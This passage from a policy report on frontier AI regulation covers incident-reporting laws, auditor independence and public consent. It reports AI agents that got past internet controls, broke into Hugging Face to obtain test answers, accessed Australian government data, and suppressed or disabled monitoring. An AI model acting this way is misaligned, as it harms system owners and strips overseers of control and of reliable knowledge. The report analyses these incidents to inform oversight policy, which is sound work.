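| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Reportable | Reportable | Amendment as necessary |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

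Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident, and announced it the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

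SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report of the break-in as a loss of control, since there is no sign that it injured anyone. The damage was also far below $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and the exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, not deception. But getting past controls isn't the same as deceiving the company that built them, and no court or agency appears to have ruled on this.

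The attack seems to fit well into the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline. However, the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and these agents ran on experimental models. The Commission also could not yet enforce the rules in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to file a report by about 23 July.

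OpenAI announced the break-in faster than any of these laws would have required. Hugging Face had already published its own account and was looking for the attacker, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, though it might have announced the break-in even if Hugging Face had not.

### Australia and the disabled monitoring

*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The Australian government learned of this in September. If OpenAI knew in June, it kept the government uninformed for about three months. If OpenAI found out only when it reviewed its records after the July attack, its monitoring had failed. A law requiring reports within 72 hours of discovery would have helped only in the first case.

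No AI law in force clearly required a report. SB 53 did not apply unless the access had injured someone or involved deceiving OpenAI, and the EU code would have raised the same doubt about experimental models. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

Even if the developer had reported the incident to California, the report might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to warn the victim. A short clause could require developers to notify the owner of any system their model has entered without permission, within a day or two of finding out. The owner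 could then change its passwords and check what the model had copied.

OpenAI reported another event in early October that fits SB 53 better. Agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the complaint as described in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. California would still have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" and that the event revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute either point. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

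### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November it sued the company for unfair business practices and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported.

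Both companies have confirmed the Hugging Face attack. The count of more than 80 is California's account of what OpenAI told it. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, discouraged employees from speaking up about safety and obstructed the investigation. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state sued.

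OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the state. He did not dispute the number in the remarks NPR quoted.

If both figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about at most a third of the incidents it knew of. Some of the others may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a harmless web page it was not supposed to visit. OpenAI may also have been working through a backlog. But according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it had published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, more than 50 incidents were still not public, which is hard to reconcile with that promise unless most of them had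 only just been discovered.

SB 53 probably required reports on few of them, if any, because most of its definition of a reportable incident depends on injuries or catastrophic damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report them all, if the bill uses "loss of control" in the same sense OpenAI did when it spoke to investigators. The state got the number because it had the power to demand information. A regulator relying only on SB 53 reports might never have learned it.

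### Why doctors report so little

Drug companies in the United States have a duty much like the one California places on AI developers. They must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. But they mostly hear about side effects from doctors and patients, who don't have to report anything.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports regulators received with an independent estimate of how many reactions occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs. Doctors may not realise that a drug caused the symptom, may assume that the reaction is already well known, or may be too busy to report it.

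Regulators can still learn from the remaining 6%. If each case independently has a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, about 50 cases give it a 95% chance of hearing of at least one (the 3/*n* rule again, since 3/0.06 is 50). That delay is tolerable when the harm is a rash, but reporting at this rate would be a poor warning system for agents that break into hospitals, because the regulator might hear of the problem only after dozens of break-ins.

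OpenAI's record can't be compared directly with these percentages, because Hazell and Shakir's studies used independent estimates of how many reactions had occurred, while the 80 includes only incidents OpenAI had found. If its monitors missed some, the true share that became public is lower than a third. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers is in a much better position than a drug company, because it can record everything its agents do and search the records afterwards, without relying on doctors to fill in forms. A developer of open-weight models has no such records of other people's use and depends on outsiders to report incidents.

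### Why pilots report so much

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

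The FAA invited pilots to report near misses, but few trusted it because it could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It now receives around 100,000 in a typical year.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace, for example, sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the pilot, stamped with the date. The FAA can still record the violation if it later discovers it independently, but the pilot can use the stamped slip to avoid a fine or suspension. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days and must not have committed another violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

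This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, because a pilot who reports a violation is safe from the penalty even if somebody else noticed it. The incentive depends on the chance of getting caught, so pilots would gain nothing from immunity if the FAA never detected violations itself.

AI developers now have a reason to report fewer incidents. OpenAI told investigators about its incidents, and California put the number on the third page of its complaint. Lawyers at other companies will probably advise their clients to count fewer things as a loss of control. The EU has offered developers a little reassurance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also doesn't promise to waive any penalty.

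A law could adapt NASA's bargain by waiving fines for a developer that reports an unintended incident on time, gives investigators its records and fixes the cause. The waiver should not cover a developer that ignored its own staff's warnings, and victims should still be able to sue. Hiding an incident would then be riskier than reporting it only if investigators could also discover unreported incidents by inspecting the developer's records, or through reports from employees and complaints from victims.

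Copying NASA's confidentiality would be harder. An anonymous pilot is difficult to identify among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Most people in the industry would recognize the company in an account of 700 agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models, even with every name removed. Anonymity is more useful for protecting individual employees, who are harder to identify among their colleagues.

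### Crashes that are hard to argue about

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. A company must report a crash that caused injury or more than minor property damage if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The company does not have to decide whether the software was at fault, which avoids many arguments over which crashes count. The agency originally set a one-day deadline for serious crashes, then extended it to five days in 2025.

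Reporting triggers for frontier developers could be similarly mechanical. A law could require a report whenever an agent connects to an outside system that its task did not authorise, uses a password nobody gave it, or switches off monitoring. An engineer can check each of these against the logs, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion. The developer would also have to report the hospital agent on its first day, before it had injured anyone. Many reports would be trivial, but developers could send those in a monthly list and keep the 72-hour notice for cases in which an agent had reached someone else's system or disabled the developer's controls.

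Car companies also know that witnesses to a crash, such as police officers, other drivers and passengers with phones, can contradict a misleading report. Video of one crash helped regulators learn that the driverless-taxi company Cruise had withheld information about it. AI incidents often have no witness outside the company. The owner of a database may not notice that an agent has copied it, and an agent that attacks only its developer's own systems has no outside victim. California alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's agents did this and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

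The vehicle agency publishes the crash reports with the companies' names, although companies can ask it to withhold the description of how a crash happened. The published counts can mislead, because a company whose cars send back detailed data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and a company with ten times as many cars on the road will usually have more crashes. An AI developer with good monitoring could likewise appear more dangerous than a careless one. Pusateri's complaint that California had singled out OpenAI has some merit, because NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta had also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't, though nobody knows how many incidents those two companies would have to disclose under subpoena.

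### Who should see the reports

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both keep incident reports confidential. Legislators had good reasons for this, since a detailed report may describe an unrepaired software flaw, and a company will write more frankly if its competitors can't read the report. But other people can use the information too. Another developer may be about to run the same test in the same flawed environment, as TWA's pilots were about to fly the same approach. Voters also can't judge whether the law is working if they never learn what happened under it.

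California must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents, first due on 1 January 2027. The state must aggregate the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful would often reveal the company involved, so the state may publish little more than the number of incidents. If the definition of an incident stays as it is, the state could report zero incidents for a year in which agents broke into another company.

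New York and the FRONTIER Act would also publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2028. New York's office may add any other information it considers relevant to safety and recommend changes to the law. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sign up to receive the reports themselves, so more than one office would see a serious case.

Secrecy is usually less necessary once engineers have repaired the flaw. OpenAI published its own technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. A law could therefore keep the first notice confidential and require, after a fixed period of perhaps 60 days, a public account that names the company. The regulator could withhold details that would still help an attacker, and could extend the period if a repair took longer.

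Somebody also has to read the reports and act on them. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer sends, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the logs behind a report. NASA's analysts can telephone the pilot, and they alert the FAA or the airport when several reports mention the same badly marked taxiway. An office doing the same for frontier models would need engineers who could recognise that two companies' agents had escaped through the same kind of flaw, and the authority to warn other developers that week.

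## Whether auditors paid by developers can be independent

An auditor who can search a developer's logs may find incidents that the developer never reported. But under the FRONTIER Act the developer would choose and pay that auditor, and might prefer one who doesn't search very hard. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

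In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories that could cause serious pollution. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The safeguards looked strict. The regulator certified each audit team and recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

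Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator's review of auditors was mostly a formality in practice. They estimated that a thorough audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories paid about 24,000 on average, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or stopped their audit work, presumably because they couldn't match those prices.

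The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half to have their audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives as 45,000 rupees per audit.
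- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a pollutant as within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often than the second measurements showed. The new rules cut this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully about the factories assigned to them than about the factories that had hired them, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the whole improvement.

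The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations in the version of the paper published in 2013. A standard deviation here measures how widely readings vary between factories. Auditors under the old rules had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations. The reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which were the most likely to face a severe penalty, so an honest audit probably does little good if nobody punishes the companies that fail it.

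The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reporting improved further in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. According to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the study, Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015.

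### A market with five clients

Central payment would be the easiest of these features to copy for AI. The government could charge frontier developers a fee and pay the auditors itself.

Random assignment is harder when there are about five frontier developers and not many more organisations that can examine their models. These organisations also specialise, so a lottery could send experts on biological weapons to check how a company monitors its AI agents. An official could instead choose a suitable auditor for each developer. This would still stop developers from picking a lenient auditor, which was probably the main benefit of random assignment.

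Assigning auditors to developers would not make them indifferent to what developers think. A Gujarat team that annoyed one factory had up to 14 others to audit, while an AI auditor might have only one client and few others to turn to. Suppose pleasing the developer brings the auditor future work worth *B*, a re-check exposes a lenient report with probability *q*, and exposure costs the auditor *L*. Leniency is profitable if *B* is greater than *qL*. In a hypothetical case where the future work is worth $5 million and re-checks expose one lenient report in five, deterring leniency requires that the auditor stand to lose more than $25 million, which a small firm may not have. Assigning auditors reduces *B*, so it doesn't rely on ruinous penalties.

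Re-checks worked in Gujarat partly because a second engineer could sample the same chimney. A regulator could similarly have a second team repeat the first team's tests on the same version of a model, although two honest teams can disagree about whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

A regulator could also test auditors on a model with a planted flaw. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. A regulator that ran such trials every year could pay auditors partly for accuracy, as Gujarat did, and would also learn how much access they need.

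### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. At Boeing, around 1,500 employees could act for the agency, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Because they worked for Boeing, they had better access than any outside auditor could get, but Boeing also decided their pay and promotion.

The Transportation Committee of the U.S. House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to describe the 737 MAX software that later pushed the aircraft's nose down in both crashes. They worried that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. The committee also obtained an internal 2016 survey in which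 39% of these representatives said they had perceived undue pressure.

Congress kept the arrangement but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees who act for it, and Boeing faces penalties if its managers interfere with them. The law also limits what the agency may delegate when a design has new safety-critical features. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect these employees' salaries and their chances of being furloughed.

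Delegation saved the FAA from hiring hundreds more engineers, and most aircraft approved this way have been very safe. But it worked badly when a reviewer's honest answer would have cost their employer a lot of money. An AI developer would face the same kind of loss if its auditor objected to a release.

### A certificate for breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. European law required PIP to have its quality controls certified by an approved private body, which the company could choose and pay. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm.

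TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

TÜV had more to lose from a scandal than it could earn from one manufacturer, and it maintained that PIP had deceived it too. Its main failure was that it didn't check the right things. Lawyers for one patient argued that PIP's invoices would have shown it wasn't buying enough medical silicone. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a certifying body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the company's business records. The body had to investigate properly only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeal court nevertheless held in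 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

A 2017 EU law on medical devices requires surprise inspections at least once every five years. It also makes shopping for a certifier harder, because a manufacturer can't apply to two for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals. However, the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier. For an AI developer, the equivalent of PIP's invoices would be records of computing use, which could reveal a training run that the developer had left out of its own account.

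### Accountants after Enron

When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investors discovered that it had hidden enormous debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million the year before for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so an auditor isn't guaranteed to be honest just because a client provides little of its income. The partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did.

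Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the lead audit partner to change every five years. A committee of independent directors must now hire the auditor. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that registers auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Its inspectors check a selection of audits to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. The company still pays the auditor, and Duflo and colleagues objected that it could still shop for a favourable report. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

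Inspection seems to have made auditors more careful. Some foreign governments barred the board's inspectors from visiting auditors of companies listed in the United States, which let the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), he found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. He found no such gap before the inspections began. This evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat's lottery, because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

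In its 2023 inspections, the board's staff still found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits examined. The board picks risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Auditors have also tried to cheat on inspections. KPMG hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and improved some of the paperwork beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Gujarat's re-checks worked partly because auditors couldn't know which readings the engineers would choose.

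Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, along with limits on how much an auditor may depend financially on a client. The inspection board could draw on decades of accounting standards, but an AI equivalent would have to write many of its own. Stricter oversight can also reduce the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small accounting firms had stopped auditing public companies after the reform. Investors lost little because these firms tended to be worse auditors, but losing many auditors would be a bigger problem in AI, which has few.

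### METR inside OpenAI

For years, developers have let outside groups test their models, mostly on terms the developers set. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it both the finished model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. To its credit, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers can't tell what the post would have contained without that requirement.

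After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR more access, letting in two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the researchers had to rely on their own AI agents for much of the reading. The researchers acknowledged in their report that their agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

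The investigation still produced a new explanation of the agents' behavior. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That difference matters to engineers who want to prevent a repeat. But OpenAI chose the investigators and decided how long they could stay. METR's usual policy is to accept free use of models from developers but no payment for its evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the developer for access.

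### What "employee-level access" was supposed to mean

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A promise of access doesn't determine who chooses the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish, and even employees with full access usually need permission to publish.

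In October METR proposed that evaluators doing independent experiments should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. This would include access to the company's training code and simulation tools.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

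| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
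| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed in October | Public reporting planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI chose all four. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because the work involves valuable secrets, but a company with unlimited discretion could use it to keep out its most persistent critics.

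OpenAI does not pay Transluce and covers only its computing, equipment and office space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But the two plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details. A harsh report could lead OpenAI to offer less access, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's own software platform at OpenAI, and OpenAI could become a paying customer for that platform.

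### Who the assessors can talk to

A developer's employees often know where its problems are. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. An engineer who hasn't been approved therefore can't discuss a concern with the team in any depth without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

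Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that could embarrass it. Apollo may, however, tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise describes the access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

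### Who controls the reports

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction has limited effect, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding will usually be confidential, and OpenAI can ask for its removal on those grounds. Both assessors may explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot.

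The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is a more serious restriction on Transluce. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about models of that kind. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers and can act on a warning, but it isn't a regulator, and outsiders would have to trust it to act.

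These terms are still better than those of METR's evaluation in June. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. When an assessor discloses refusals, readers can judge how far to trust its reports that it found no problems. Disclosure also gives OpenAI more reason to approve requests, but if OpenAI still refuses, the assessor doesn't get the evidence.

### The audit laws beside Gujarat

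The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to much of what OpenAI's assessors have to request. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a very large developer would have to give its licensed auditor, the IVO, unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrowly drawn security rules. The IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access. But the bill and California's two laws on AI auditors, which Mondaq summarises, include little of what improved the audits in Gujarat.

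| What worked in Gujarat | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, from licensed IVOs if it is very large |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No central pool; IVOs report funding sources every year | Developer pays; a compliance auditor's fee may not depend on the result |
| Surprise re-checks of a random sample | None; the state can investigate alleged violations | The government can order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but need not do so |
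| Extra pay for accurate reports | None; violations can lead to removal from the register | None; an IVO can lose its licence over inadequate safeguards that it failed to report |

Both American designs rely more on the kinds of safeguards Gujarat had before the experiment, such as official certification and the threat of losing it, and add stricter rules on conflicts of interest. California's ban on auditors reviewing their own earlier work could matter a good deal in such a small field. Apollo, for example, has already worked with OpenAI on testing ways to prevent scheming. If OpenAI uses those methods, Apollo might have to leave auditing them to another firm.

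The bill's threat to revoke licences would be stronger than Gujarat's if officials carried it out. But if only three IVOs were qualified, revoking one's licence might leave a developer with nobody to hire, which could make officials reluctant to do it. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

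Random re-checks would require only a small amendment. The bill lets the under secretary order an assessment from "a licensed IVO", which apparently need not be the one the developer hired. Congress could require a certain number of these assessments every year, with the IVO and the subject chosen at random and kept secret until the work begins.

California's November advice goes further, since the state would consider assigning auditors itself. Congress could also have auditors assigned to the few very large developers. The FRONTIER Act already has the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to pay for a register, and the department could collect fees to pay auditors in the same way.

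## Whether the public can give or refuse consent

Officials can learn from an honest audit how dangerous a model is, but not whether the people exposed to the danger accept it. Supporters of a consent requirement want to ask those people or their representatives. Medical researchers do this with almost every patient they enrol. Officials and scientists have also tried it, with mixed results, for modified mosquitoes, nuclear waste and climate experiments.

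### Asking one patient at a time

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011) generally bars researchers in American drug trials from enrolling anyone without the informed consent of that person or a legal representative. Researchers must give them enough opportunity to consider the decision and minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. They must also explain certain things beforehand, including the purpose of the study, its foreseeable risks, the alternatives and the participant's right to leave at any time without penalty.

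Suppose a doctor asks a woman with asthma to help test a new inhaler. She can take the leaflet home, show it to her sister and say no. If she joins and the inhaler makes her heart race, she can stop using it. Her refusal keeps only her out of the trial, so giving each person a veto is practical in medicine but not for a frontier model.

### Patients who cannot be asked

People whose hearts have stopped can't consent to a new treatment, and paramedics can't wait for a relative to arrive and consent for them. According to *Research Without Consent* (2003), this problem almost shut down American resuscitation research for nearly four years in the 1990s. The FDA responded with what its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement.

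Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics board can approve a trial without consent only if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the new one might benefit these patients directly. It must also be impossible to get consent in time or to identify the patients in advance. A doctor who is not taking part in the trial has to agree. The researchers must then provide several substitutes for consent:

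- They consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come.
- They tell those communities about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial, and publish the results afterwards.
- They set up an independent committee to monitor the data.
- If they can't reach a legal representative, they try to find another family member while there is still time to treat the patient, and ask whether that person objects.
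- They tell the patient or the family about the trial as soon as they can, and anyone who wants to leave it may do so.

If a board refuses to approve a trial, the company behind it must tell the FDA and any other board it asks to review a similar trial. The company therefore can't quietly look for a more lenient board in the way that a factory in Gujarat could look for a more lenient auditor.

These substitutes can be weak in practice. Between 2003 and 2006, ambulance crews in several American cities gave badly injured patients an experimental blood substitute called PolyHeme. Hospitals held community meetings, and residents who objected could opt out by wearing a special bracelet, but few people will wear a bracelet every day in case of a car crash. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others. The difference could have been due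 to chance, but the FDA refused to approve the product.

The reasoning behind the exception for emergency trials doesn't justify releasing a frontier model without consent. A developer might ask for a similar exception because, as in an emergency trial, nobody can identify in advance the people the release will harm. But the man whose heart has stopped is already dying, and the treatment might save him. The hospital patient in Peru from the earlier example may be in no danger from a cyberattack until someone releases the model, and she may gain nothing from it.

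The safeguards in the rule for emergency medical trials would improve on SB 53, under which the public may learn about a model's risks only on the day customers get access. Under a similar rule for AI models, people would hear about the risks while officials could still change the plan, and an independent committee would monitor what happened after the release.

### Two votes on one mosquito trial

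In August 2016 the FDA approved a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small suburb of Key West, Florida. The British company Oxitec had given male mosquitoes a gene that kills their offspring, so releasing enough of them should shrink the local population of *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads Zika and dengue. Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district held two non-binding votes that November, one in Key Haven and one in all of Monroe County, according to the O'Neill Institute.

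The ballot question in Key Haven was whether voters favoured an "effectiveness trial" to suppress "an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases", according to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016). Its wording included the possible benefit but none of the possible risks. Even so, 65% of Key Haven's voters said no, while 58% across the county said yes (WLRN, 2016).

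Phil Goodman, chairman of the mosquito control board, said he was very happy with the county's vote. He thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about the trial's safety, and he expected the board to hold the trial elsewhere in the county (Medical Xpress, *Florida Keys split on using genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight Zika*, 2016). The board then voted three to two to approve a contract with Oxitec (Gov1, *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*).

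Oxitec later switched to a newer strain of mosquito, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced the FDA as regulator. The EPA invited public comments and, by opponents' count, received more than 31,000 against the trial and 56 in favour. The EPA granted a permit in 2020. The mosquito board approved the trial that August, and Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes on three other islands in the Keys in spring 2021, without a new referendum.

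The officials therefore respected Key Haven's refusal even though they didn't have to, but they never gave the three other islands their own vote. They could say that the county had already agreed. Mosquitoes are a problem for the whole county, and if every neighbourhood could refuse a trial, there might be nowhere to test the method. But most people who voted yes knew that the trial would take place in someone else's neighbourhood. A vote by a large group is weak evidence of consent when a small part of the group bears most of the risk.

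### Where to bury nuclear waste

Most people who use nuclear power live far from where the waste will end up. Finland, Canada and the United States have given local people very different degrees of control over where it goes.

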